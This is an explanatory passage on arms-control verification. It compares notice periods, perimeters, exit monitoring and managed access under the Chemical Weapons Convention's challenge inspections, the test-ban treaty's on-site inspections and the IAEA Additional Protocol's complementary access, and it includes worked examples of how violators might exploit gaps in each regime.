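The other dispute is about allegations that Sudan's army used chlorine as a weapon. *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (The National, September 2026) described a challenge inspection as an option open to any member state. By late November some states had asked for clarification, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state news agency report on a speech by the OPCW's head. The Council was still examining the allegations on 30 November, according to *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (allAfrica, 2026).

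The ten days allowed for a reply would give a violator extra warning, twice as long as the longest lawful gap between notice and access. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust such consultations before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, as does Greengarden. The convention says only that states "should, whenever possible" try to resolve the matter first, and negotiators chose that wording to replace a stricter "shall".

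Governments also hesitate to request inspections for reasons unrelated to the timetable. The evidence in a request could expose an intelligence source. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never requested an inspection. Greengarden reports Tucker's view that the United States may have held back to protect intelligence. The accused state might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden suggests having several states make the request together, so that no single government is an obvious target.

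## Perimeters and exit monitoring at chemical sites

The state that requests a challenge inspection proposes the first perimeter, and the inspected state may propose a larger one. The final perimeter determines where the inspectors wait, which exits they watch and how much ground they must search in 84 hours. These rules, like the timetable, are in Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

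### Drawing the requested perimeter

The requesting state has to describe the site as precisely as it can, using a diagram based on a reference point, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so the coordinates are precise enough to identify the plant but too coarse to place a line beside a particular wall. To show where the requested perimeter runs, the state should also provide a map and a diagram of it, if possible.

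The requested perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building or other structure, and at least 10 metres outside any security enclosure the requesting state wants to include. It may not cut through an existing security enclosure. If the requested perimeter breaks these rules, the inspection team redraws it. According to Tucker, the perimeter must also be continuous even if the site consists of several separate areas, so it takes in the land between them.

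A map sent by fax may not show which side of a road the requested perimeter follows. Tucker distinguishes clarifying such details from proposing a different perimeter. In the workshop's fictional case, the form naming the site came with no map or diagram, and the government saw the requested perimeter only after the first inspectors had landed. At the site, the team may use positioning equipment and landmarks to check that its hosts have driven it to the right place.

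### Proposing an alternative perimeter

The alternative perimeter has to enclose the requested one, so the inspected state can add land but not remove any. The line should normally run close to the security fence, if there is one, and meet at least two of these three tests:

- Its area is not significantly greater than that of the requested perimeter.
- It is a short, uniform distance from the requested perimeter.
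- At least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

The convention gives no figure for "significantly greater" or "short", and it says only that the state "should seek" to meet the tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical Weapons Convention Compliance Policy Guidance* (2010), an instruction the US military has since replaced, set a firmer rule for American forces, under which an alternative perimeter "must" meet two of the three tests.

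The inspected state can always get the alternative perimeter it proposed by waiting, because that perimeter becomes final if talks at the site fail to produce agreement within 72 hours. But the state must give inspectors access inside the requested perimeter as well as the final one, so it cannot use its own perimeter to keep them out of the area they came to see.

Tucker gives two reasons why a state might still want a larger boundary. Inspectors waiting for access work in a band outside the boundary, so moving it outward keeps them away from sensitive buildings. A larger site also has more places to hide items removed from suspicious buildings. Inspectors without good intelligence would then face what the workshop called a "needle in the haystack" problem.

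But a larger perimeter can also help the inspectors. In the fictional case, the requested perimeter ran between the plant's fence and a railway on one side, and between the fence and a highway on another. The government proposed following the outer edge of the railway and the south side of the highway, which put part of the inspectors' band on public land. The team leader's orders allowed him to accept an alternative if it met the treaty's tests, made the exits substantially easier to monitor and did not materially weaken the inspection. OPCW headquarters accepted the government's proposal with one change.

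### An example with a fenced plant

Suppose a fence encloses a rectangular plant measuring 600 by 400 metres. The requesting state draws its perimeter 10 metres outside the fence, making a rectangle of 620 by 420 metres, or 26 hectares. The inspected state might respond with either alternative in the table. The numbers are invented.

| | Close alternative | Wide alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 720 by 520 metres | 1,200 by 900 metres |
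| Area | 37 hectares, 1.4 times the request | 108 hectares, 4.1 times the request |
| Distance from requested perimeter | 50 metres on every side | 30 to 550 metres |
| View of requested perimeter | Clear on all sides | Clear on the west side only |
| Tests met | At least two | One |

The close alternative meets the distance and visibility criteria, so the two sides need not argue about whether 1.4 times the area is "significantly greater". However, it moves the band where inspectors can take soil samples from 10 to 60 metres from the fence out to 60 to 110 metres, and they cannot sample the nearer ground until they get access.

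The wide alternative meets only one test. On its east side, the inspectors would start work 560 metres from the fence. If that side also contained a disused warehouse, a lorry could carry drums there from the plant without crossing the line the inspectors were watching. The drums would still be inside the final perimeter, so the team could look for them once it had access, but it would have four times as much land to search in the same 84 hours.

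The inspectors could reject the wide alternative perimeter as a breach of the guidelines, but the government could hold out until that perimeter became final. The inspectors' main remedy would then be their report, which Tucker says must evaluate how much access the state provided. A state that wants to look innocent has reason to avoid a critical report, but a state hiding drums may prefer criticism to having them found.

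### Watching the exits

Under the convention, "securing the site" means monitoring its exits. Nobody has to close the gates, and the plant may keep working.

Within 12 hours of the inspection team arriving in the country, the inspected state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or videos, or use chemical detection equipment supplied by the team. It can also let some of the inspectors go to the site early and do the recording themselves.

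When the team reaches the alternative or final perimeter, whichever comes first, the state hands over its records and the inspectors take over exit monitoring. They identify the exits and log and film the traffic. They may also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They have the right to search departing vehicles, subject to managed access.

The inspectors do all this in a band up to 50 metres wide, measured outward from the perimeter. There they may take samples of air, soil and waste water and use monitoring instruments, though directional ones must point inward. They need permission to enter any building in the band. At a declared facility, the inspected state can decide whether the band runs inside the perimeter, outside it or on both sides.

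The inspectors may not search people, departing private cars, or any vehicle entering the site. A lorry could therefore bring in cleaning fluid, fresh paint and replacement pipes while the team watched. An employee could carry out a hard disk in a coat pocket, and the convention has no rule on data that leaves the site by cable.

Exit monitoring also "may not unreasonably hamper or delay" the site's normal operation, which limits how long inspectors can hold up departing vehicles. In one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

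A violator who knew about that priority would use a small van. Inspectors could respond by choosing some vehicles at random, since the convention lets the two sides agree on random selective access as an extra procedure at the exits, along with sensors and sample analysis. Suppose 40 goods vehicles leave in a day, 3 of them carry evidence and the team searches 10 at random. The chance that it searches at least one of the three is

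1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%.

That would probably deter a cautious government from using goods vehicles, but its staff could still use their own cars.

Monitoring takes a lot of people. At the fictional plant, two road gates needed watching day and night, and the team added a third post on a bridge with a view of the fence along the river. Two people at each post, in three eight-hour shifts, would require 18 of the 30 inspectors. The team can spare them while it waits outside, but once access begins, inspectors posted at the gates are unavailable to inspect the buildings. The fictional government offered to seal all the gates but one, which would have freed most of the monitors. It made this possible by sending the workforce home, which also left almost nobody to interview.

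Inspectors at different gates also need radios, and the inspected state assigns the frequencies. By the end of May 2025, 107 of the convention's 193 member states had given the OPCW no information on the frequencies its teams could use.

### The gap before the first log

Up to 24 hours can pass between notice and the first entry in the log, even if the team lands as early as the convention allows. In that time, a plant that loaded one lorry an hour could send out 24 lorries before anyone had to record their number plates.

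The inspectors may then wait much longer for a record they can trust. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered monitoring by the inspected state "utterly lacking in credibility", because the government under suspicion keeps the log. The table shows how long a site could go without independent monitoring under the convention's limits and in the workshop's fictional case, where the first inspectors landed 13 hours after notice.

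| Who must record vehicles leaving | Convention's limits, with the earliest landing | Fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Hours 0 to 24 | Hours 0 to 25 |
| Inspected state | Hours 24 to 48 | Hours 25 to 46 |
| Inspectors | From hour 48 | From hour 46 |

Inspectors can learn little about cargo from even an accurate exit log. If the log showed that 15 tankers left overnight from a plant that normally sends out two, inspectors would have good reason to ask about them but would not have a sample. In the fictional case, the team leader therefore had orders to request cargo manifests for departing military and commercial vehicles and to negotiate for searches of their cargo bays.

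He also had orders to get some inspectors to the requested perimeter as soon as possible after landing. Tucker recommends that this advance party include one person for each entrance, plus one extra. Sending an advance party would be the simplest way to shorten the untrusted period, and a government that wanted to appear cooperative could agree to it. The convention does not require governments to agree, and the fictional government refused.

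None of these measures covers the first 12 hours after notice, when no inspectors are in the country. A stricter treaty could make the state start its log as soon as it receives notice. The main objection is that the state may not yet have seen the exact perimeter line and needs time to get cameras and staff to the gates. That could justify a few hours' delay at a remote site, but not 24 hours at a guarded plant, whose staff already control the gates.

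### Putting the rules into practice

US military planning suggests that a well-prepared state could start recording exits much sooner. Under the 2010 guidance, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which handles inspections of US military sites, would email the armed services as soon as it learned of a challenge and expect confirmation within 30 minutes. A team of specialists was to reach the site within 12 hours of the first notification, which was also the earliest the inspectors could land. The guidance nevertheless scheduled exit recording to start 11.5 hours after the landing, half an hour before the treaty's deadline, and allowed the full 12 hours if necessary.

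The same guidance shows that enlarging a perimeter has drawbacks for the inspected state. On hearing of a challenge, commanders had to work out which of their assets lay inside the requested area and which others a larger perimeter would take in. On a crowded base, moving the line outward could expose a neighbouring unit's secrets to inspectors who had shown no interest in them. US representatives were also expected to observe the perimeter talks when an ally hosting American forces received a challenge, in case the boundary or the 50 metres beyond it took in an American facility, ship or aircraft.

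Ships and military aircraft were also a possible way around exit monitoring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders that they would not normally have to stay in a foreign port or airfield past their scheduled departure, and should not allow an inspection while under way unless ordered to. Inspectors would have the right to log a ship's departure and ask to search it under managed access. But a warship carries many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so inspectors could expect to see very little of it.

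The US Defense Department planned to practise all this every year, with the services taking turns so that none had to host more than once in three years. The OPCW's own exercises have ranged from simple call-outs to full-scale inspection trials. In April 2025, 18 of its inspectors also took a course in diplomatic negotiation, sponsored by the United Kingdom, that included role-playing. This is useful preparation for perimeter talks, because the inspected state can get the perimeter it wants by waiting.

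### Computers under managed access

Once the inspectors have access, they negotiate with the inspected state over what they may see. Part X lists protective measures that the state may take, including shrouding computers and other electronic systems, or logging them off and turning off devices that display data. The treaty describes these measures as the state's right and leaves the extent of access to negotiation, although Tucker's workshop thought that a state could use them only with the inspectors' agreement.

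These measures do little harm when inspectors can examine the pipes instead, but they cause more trouble when the suspicion depends on records. The workshop wanted inspectors who could audit production logs, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices to check the plant's account and find new leads. Most plants now keep such records on computers.

In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so its inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed. The fictional team's six tonnes of equipment included an X-ray machine but nothing for copying a disk. Copying one might also have broken the rules, because inspectors may not seek information that is clearly unrelated to the suspicion or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Those restrictions would cover most of what is on a company's disks.

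A state that gives less than full access to places, activities or information must make every reasonable effort to clarify the concern by other means. The convention suggests physical methods, such as lifting part of a shroud. Tucker describes a similar compromise for a pilot plant, where one inspector walks through while the others wait at the door. Neither method helps with a computer, because it looks the same whatever is stored on it.

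The inspected state could instead print the relevant purchase records, or let an inspector watch while an employee searches the database. Staff would still control what the inspector saw, and they could have edited the records during the notice period. The OPCW had left digital cameras off its list of approved equipment because digital images were too easy to manipulate, and a printout from a suspected plant deserves at least as much doubt. British officials advised inspected states to use paperwork that domestic law already requires. If a plant sent its purchase records to a regulator months earlier, its staff cannot alter the regulator's copy after the OPCW names the site.

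## The test ban treaty and its six-day arrival, 1996

Chemical inspectors look for equipment and residues that a guilty state may be able to move or clean. Inspectors under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would look for the remains of an explosion, most likely deep underground. Some of that evidence fades within days on its own, and much of the rest is too deep to remove. The treaty therefore allows more than a week between notifying a state of a request and starting work on the ground, which is longer than under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

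The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna is preparing to carry out on-site inspections. It also runs a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves and sound, and sample the air for radioactivity. The network can locate a suspicious event but may not identify it. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, cite a British view that no remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* describes such an inspection as a challenge inspection in all but name, because it happens only at a member state's request and the accused state cannot refuse it.

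No state can request an inspection under the treaty yet. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and at the end of November 2026 it was not in force. Tonga, which is not on the list, became the 179th state to ratify in July, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Lederer (2026) reported in August, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, that the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states refuse to ratify. The United States and Russia had threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November that inspections would become possible only after the treaty entered into force.

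### From the request to the first measurement

Article IV of the treaty, published by CTBTO (2023), sets the main deadlines. A protocol adds the rules for travel and fieldwork. *On-Site Inspections*, a US government analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains it paragraph by paragraph. The table gives the latest time for each step.

| Latest time after the request | Event |
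|---|---|
| 2 hours | Director-General acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | Director-General passes it to the accused state |
| 96 hours | Executive Council decides whether to inspect |
| 6 days | Team lands at the point of entry |
| 7.5 days | Team reaches the inspection area, 36 hours after landing |
| 9 days | Inspection begins, 72 hours after landing |
| 29 days | Team sends a progress report, 25 days after approval |
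| 64 days | Inspection ends, 60 days after approval, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

While the Council considers the request, the Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours. The Council's 96 hours run from the moment it receives the request and do not pause while it waits for the answer.

Chalmers and Wingo describe another procedure that also takes up to 96 hours, in which a state asks the Council to obtain clarification without requesting an inspection. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the accused state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states "should, whenever possible" try to resolve a concern before requesting an inspection, but using this procedure could delay the start of the timetable in the table by four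 days.

The formal notice period is only 24 hours before landing. By then the accused state has known about the request for days. It also knows the place, because the request must include the estimated coordinates of the event and a map of the proposed area, whereas a state requesting a chemical inspection can hold back the location until just before the formal notice. If the team uses all the time allowed, warning time is therefore

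6 days + 36 hours − up to 6 hours = 7.25 to 7.5 days

before inspectors reach the area, and up to nine days before they start work.

According to CTBTO's *Overview of an On-Site Inspection*, the first 36 hours after landing cover briefings, initial negotiations, equipment checks and travel. The inspectors use the next 36 hours to set up a base. Both periods are maximums, and according to the US government's analysis, the treaty does not require inspectors to wait that long.

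The vote could be a larger obstacle than the journey. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for the inspection, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. If both are members, 20 abstentions, absences or votes against would stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Chalmers and Wingo note that a state may be unable to share secret satellite or seismic evidence with the governments whose votes it needs, or that those governments may not trust the evidence.

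### An area instead of a perimeter

A state that has detected a suspicious tremor has only an estimated location and a margin of error, so it can't draw a line around a fence as it could for a suspected chemical plant. The treaty therefore provides for an inspection area, which must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres, and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction.

A circular area of the maximum size would have a radius of about 18 kilometres, so it would contain the explosion if the estimated location were off by no more than that. The 50-kilometre limit rules out long strips. An area one kilometre wide and a thousand kilometres long, the example in the US government's analysis, would let a state search along a whole border or railway after a single tremor. Under the limit, the longest rectangle covering 1,000 square kilometres would measure about 45 by 22 kilometres.

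The Director-General sets the boundary in the inspection mandate after considering the technical data and consulting the requesting state. The inspected state has no right to propose an alternative, so it cannot spend three days disputing the boundary, as it could under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It can point out places it considers irrelevant and use managed access to protect sensitive ones.

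The circle would be 112 kilometres around and very hard to guard, since the team may have no more than 40 members except when it is drilling. The protocol also doesn't allow exit monitoring. The lack of it matters less than it would at a chemical plant, because nobody can remove a cavity hundreds of metres underground.

The difficulty is finding the right spot. With 40 inspectors, each would have 25 square kilometres to search. The team would start with methods that cover large areas, such as flights, radiation surveys and seismometers, and use the results to choose where to sample.

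### Aftershocks

An underground explosion leaves fractured rock that continues to crack and settle. Seismometers placed in the inspection area can record these small aftershocks and show where they cluster, which may narrow the search from hundreds of square kilometres to a few. The aftershocks cannot prove that the explosion was nuclear, since chemical explosions also cause them.

Aftershocks become rarer in a fairly regular way. In the simplest form of Omori's law, which seismologists also use for earthquakes, the daily number falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of days since the explosion. The number between day *a* and day *b* is then

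N = K ln(b/a),

where *K* depends on the explosion and the rock. Suppose a state requests an inspection three days after an explosion and every later step takes as long as the treaty allows. The inspectors start work on day 12. In the next 20 days they could record K ln(32/12), or about 0.98*K*, aftershocks. If they had somehow started on day 3, they could have recorded 2.04*K* in 20 days. Nine days of procedure and travel would therefore cost them about half the aftershocks, but not all of them.

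The number of aftershocks also varies with the size of the explosion. *Analysis of Source Physics Experiment Explosion Triggered Aftershocks* (2020) describes four chemical explosions in a deep borehole in Nevada. The 50-ton explosion set off thousands of tiny aftershocks and the 10-ton explosion hundreds, but an array of 22 sensors detected none after either of the two 1-ton explosions. Rock type matters as well. In *An Explosion Aftershock Model with Application to On-Site Inspection*, Ford and Labak used records from the old American and Soviet test sites to make separate forecasts for soft and hard rock, so that inspectors could plan where and how long to listen. Such forecasts are uncertain. After two chemical explosions in Nevada granite, seismometers recorded no aftershocks, although a forecast had suggested at least one or two within a week.

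### Xenon and argon

Radioactive gases can prove that an explosion was nuclear, which aftershocks cannot. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they produce several radioactive forms of xenon, some directly and some through the decay of iodine. Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with rock and can seep up through cracks. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, but the proportions of the different forms help to show its source and age.

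Argon-37 forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in rock and soil. Chemical explosives release no neutrons, so a large mining blast would not produce it. *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection* (Aalseth, Day and colleagues, 2010) describes its 35-day half-life as long enough to complete an inspection before the gas decays and becomes too hard to detect.

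The table uses the same case as before, with a request on day 3. It shows how much of each gas would remain, calculated from half-lives alone.

| Gas | Half-life | Day 12: inspection starts | Day 32: progress report due | Day 67: 60-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9 hours | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 2% | Under 0.01% | Almost none |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
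| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 79% | 53% | 27% |

Actual quantities of xenon, particularly xenon-131m, fall more slowly at first because decaying iodine keeps adding to them. Gas from a deep explosion may also take days or weeks to reach the surface, so inspectors who arrived earlier might have to wait for it. A well-sealed explosion might release very little.

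These figures nevertheless show roughly how long each kind of evidence lasts. Xenon-135 decays away before any team could arrive. Xenon-133 is useful mainly in the first few weeks, while argon-37 can last for months. If an inspection used its full extension and ended on day 137, about 7% of the argon-37 would remain.

How long argon-37 remains useful also depends on the natural background, since cosmic rays produce a little of it in ordinary soil. *Development of a low-level Ar-37 calibration standard* (2016) puts the background at 1 to 200 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. A millibecquerel is one radioactive decay every 1,000 seconds. By 2010, Aalseth and colleagues had built a detector sensitive to about 45 millibecquerels per cubic metre, so the main difficulty was telling a weak signal from a high background. If an explosion left a hypothetical 3,200 millibecquerels per cubic metre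 in the soil, the level would take four half-lives, or 140 days, to fall to the top of the natural range.

The treaty orders its inspection techniques roughly by how quickly the evidence fades. Inspectors may monitor aftershocks, measure radiation and take samples from the start. They must wait until after the first 25 days to use active seismic surveys, which can find cavities and rubble. Drilling into the cavity for radioactive debris needs separate approval from a majority of the Council. Cavities and buried debris last far longer than xenon, so inspectors lose little by looking for them later.

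Very small tests are hard to detect however quickly inspectors arrive. Chalmers and Wingo, citing the US National Academy of Sciences, say that an inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion more powerful than about 100 tons of conventional explosive. To be 90% sure of evading the seismic network, a state would have to keep its test below roughly the same size.

### What the inspected state could do with a week

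The state that carried out the test knew the location beforehand, so it could have removed drilling rigs, cables and vehicles before the test or immediately afterwards, without waiting for an accusation. A week's warning gives it more time to level the ground and brief its staff, and perhaps to set off mining blasts that confuse the seismic record. But the state cannot make argon decay faster, and it would struggle to dig out a radioactive cavity without attracting attention.

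The inspected state gains only a little by delaying the inspectors. About 12% of the remaining xenon-133 and 2% of the remaining argon-37 decay each day. If the state held the team up for the full 72 hours after landing, when the inspectors could have started after 24, it would gain two days, during which less than a quarter of the xenon-133 would decay. About 40% would decay during the four days the Council has to vote. Most of the loss before fieldwork therefore occurs during the CTBTO's own preparations, and nearly all of it would occur even if the state cooperated.

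That is why a treaty can allow days of warning before an inspection of a suspected nuclear test site but not of a centrifuge hall, where operators could remove gas cylinders within hours. The CTBTO still insists on speed because its inspectors want to arrive before aftershocks stop and short-lived gases disappear.

### Moving a team in six days

The CTBTO has never had to meet the six-day deadline in a real case, and its exercises have tested only parts of it. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes a launch exercise in April 2012 that was mainly a headquarters rehearsal, with little travel. That September, more than 90 people practised arriving, setting up and later packing up. They moved 65 tonnes of equipment and put up 17 tents in seven working days. Those seven days also included the work that follows an inspection, so the exercise does not show that the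 team would have missed the 72-hour limit.

In 2026 about 250 experts took part in a larger exercise in Namibia, from 10 October to 20 November. By 16 October, inspectors had started to search about 900 square kilometres (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The organisers had sent about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Cargo ships from Europe take weeks to reach Namibia, so the exercise cannot have tested whether all that equipment could arrive within six days.

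## Complementary access under the Additional Protocol, 1997

The CTBTO cannot inspect anything until its treaty takes effect, but the IAEA already has the right to visit places in more than 130 countries at a day's notice, and in some cases at two hours' notice.

The IAEA gained the right to complementary access after its inspections failed in Iraq. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material, but the standard agreement largely confined inspectors to set points in declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive weapons programme in Iraq that annual inspections had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) notes that Iraq had done some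 of the work in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting.

The Model Additional Protocol is a template, and each state decides whether to sign its own version. The text for the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states, the European Commission's *Additional Protocol* (1999), follows the model closely. A state must describe every building on its nuclear sites and supply a map. It must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and factories that make centrifuges and other listed equipment. The protocol bars the IAEA from verifying this information "mechanistically or systematically", so the agency has to choose where to go.

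### What the state owes at each kind of place

Article 5 lists the places the IAEA can visit, and the state's duty is weaker at some of them.

| Place | Purpose of the visit | If the state cannot grant access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Check for undeclared nuclear material or activities | No exception |
| Declared mines, and places holding certain other uranium, thorium or nuclear waste | Check for undeclared nuclear material or activities | No exception |
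| Decommissioned facilities | Confirm that the facility is out of use | No exception |
| Other declared places, such as a centrifuge workshop | Resolve a question about the state's declaration, or an inconsistency | State must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay |
| Anywhere else the IAEA names | Resolve a question about the state's declaration, or an inconsistency | Same duty, which the state may meet at an adjacent place |

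The right to go anywhere else is the closest the protocol comes to a challenge inspection, but it is the weakest of its access rights. Inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples there, such as soil, water or surface wipes. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results do not settle the question. A state with a secret workshop would therefore have the notice period, plus the time the laboratory needs, before inspectors had a formal right to examine the machines.

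The protocol does not define when a state is "unable" to grant access. A government might lack the legal power to enter private property, or it might use the law as an excuse.

### When two hours applies

The IAEA must generally give at least 24 hours' notice. It can shorten this to two hours for any place on a site its inspectors are already visiting, either for an inspection or to check a building against its declared design. In exceptional circumstances, it can give less than two hours.

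Both notice periods run until inspectors get access, so they include travel from the airport. The 12-hour period under the Chemical Weapons Convention runs only until the team lands.

The state draws the boundary of the site, which determines where the two-hour rule can apply. The protocol defines a site as the area the state marks out in the design information for a nuclear facility, or for certain smaller places that use nuclear material. Closed facilities count until the state has decommissioned them. The state must include nearby installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste stores and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material).

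A state may gain by enlarging the perimeter under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Additional Protocol it gains by drawing the site boundary tightly, because inspectors have to give 24 hours' notice for a building outside it. They also need a specific question about that building, unless it belongs to a category the state must always open. The IAEA can ask what happens at any outside location it thinks is connected with the site. The state must make every reasonable effort to answer, and the IAEA can then request access to the location.

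The table shows how the rules apply to a waste store on a reactor site and a declared centrifuge workshop outside that site. The times are invented, and both places operate from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday.

| Place | Notice given | Earliest access | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste store, with inspectors already at the reactor | Tuesday 9:00 | Tuesday 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Workshop | Tuesday 9:00 | Wednesday 9:00 | 24 hours |
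| Workshop | Friday 15:00 | Monday 9:00 | 66 hours |

The time in the last row is so long because access takes place only during regular working hours, unless the state agrees otherwise. Inspectors who want surprise are therefore better off not giving notice on a Friday.

Two hours is probably enough to carry papers and a few small containers out of the waste store, but not to dismantle a hot cell. In 66 hours a crew could probably remove the machines from a small workshop, and the protocol has no exit monitoring to record the lorries.

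An IAEA practice guide (2014) describes real cases. On the second day of a design visit to a research reactor, inspectors used the opening meeting to hand over a two-hour notice for access to waste treatment and storage buildings on the same site. On a similar visit, inspectors walked around with the state's declaration and a satellite image, and found that two apparent discrepancies were a demolished shed and a tree's shadow.

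The 24-hour rule has caused more practical trouble. The IAEA once gave notice for a shut-down nuclear power station late in the working day, when all the staff there had gone home. It later agreed to notify such places early in the day. Notice for a uranium mine more than 100 km from the nearest town is typically longer than 24 hours, because officials have to charter a plane and find four-wheel-drive vehicles.

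### What the notice contains and what may precede it

The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for access and the activities the inspectors plan. Operators can use this to find the right keys and staff, but a dishonest operator can also learn from it whether to expect cameras, radiation detectors or sampling.

If the IAEA has a question or has found an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain before requesting access. It can skip this step if it considers that the delay would prejudice the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer. The protocol sets no deadline for the explanation, so a state may have a strong hint of a visit long before the formal notice. According to the IAEA guide, operators might anticipate even a two-hour request after declaring important changes to a site or receiving a request for clarification.

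### Why negotiators chose 24 hours and two hours

A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. In a companion volume of the same title, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) trace the negotiations through the committee's records. The IAEA's staff had proposed no notice for access at sites where inspectors were already working, and 24 hours' notice everywhere else.

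Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany wanted 24 hours' notice in every case. Many such proposals reflected a practical worry that the officials escorting inspectors might themselves have no access to a building that held no nuclear material. The staff replied that it would be unreasonable to demand 24 hours' notice from an inspector who asked what was behind a door in a control room. They accepted that a state might reasonably want some notice for a neighbouring building that was not in daily use.

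Other governments asked for more notice. Algeria proposed at least 36 hours for all locations, and Egypt and Syria at least 48. The United States, the United Kingdom, Finland, New Zealand and Nigeria opposed even 24 hours for inspectors who were already on a site. The staff then explained that by "no notice" they had meant short notice, and that field trials had worked with two hours' notice at most.

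In January 1997 Germany proposed a compromise under which the IAEA would generally give 24 hours' notice but could shorten this on a site to "two hours or even less". The United States supported the proposal, saying that existing agreements already allowed unannounced inspections and that the IAEA's practice was to give two hours' notice of them. Australia wanted two hours to be the minimum, and the final text sets that minimum but allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances.

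The 24-hour figure also had a precedent in the standard safeguards agreement, which required at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of plutonium and of uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others. Syria and Saudi Arabia made a late request for 48 or 72 hours, arguing that some countries needed longer to admit inspectors and their equipment. The chairman cited the existing rule and declined to reopen the question.

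Negotiators thus took both numbers largely from existing practice, which already included two-hour access to centrifuge halls. Rosenthal and colleagues record arguments about escorts, property and border formalities, but no estimate of how long a state would need to hide anything, and the field trials did not produce one either. Inspectors already on a site got into other places there within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases, which suggests that a cooperative host rarely needs two hours but does not show what an uncooperative one could remove in that time.

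Delegates also disagreed about what counted as "exceptional circumstances". Japan suggested a "hot pursuit" or a clear and present danger, as in Iraq. The staff found "hot pursuit" too dramatic and wanted the term to include cases where an inspector saw something puzzling. South Korea wanted a strict reading. The text does not define the term, and the IAEA alone decides when it applies. Its 2014 guide gives the example of a shipment that would leave before two hours had passed.

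### Managed access and delay

A state may request managed access for three purposes: to prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. Germany also proposed covering "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. The committee left the word out.

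The state decides which information is commercially sensitive. But managed access must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The negotiators understood that the IAEA would judge what was necessary.

Operators may set a route that avoids sensitive equipment, or have security staff review the inspectors' photographs. One state with a large nuclear industry told the IAEA how it uses the 24 hours' notice. A communications centre, open day and night, receives the notice and puts the responsible officials on a conference call. The officials contact the site and aim to meet its managers there 1.5 to 2 hours before the visit starts. They may then walk through the site and decide whether to shroud equipment, turn off computer screens or stop operations. A state with something to hide could use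 the same walk-through to check that nothing incriminating was visible.

State officials have the right to accompany the inspectors, provided that this does not delay or otherwise impede them. The protocol has no equivalent of the 72 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for perimeter talks at the site, so once the notice period has passed, the state has no further period in which it can lawfully delay the inspectors.

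Managed access is the weak point. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record on how the two sides should agree on arrangements at such short notice. States may tell the IAEA in their declarations where they expect to need managed access, which the staff said had helped avoid surprises in the trials. But this is optional, so an argument over a shrouded machine could begin when the inspectors arrive.

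### From the IAEA to an American factory

The United States, which has nuclear weapons, accepted the protocol voluntarily and can exclude activities of direct national security significance. Its version serves mainly to help the IAEA develop better methods for states without nuclear weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). American law still shows what must happen within the 24 hours if the place belongs to a private company.

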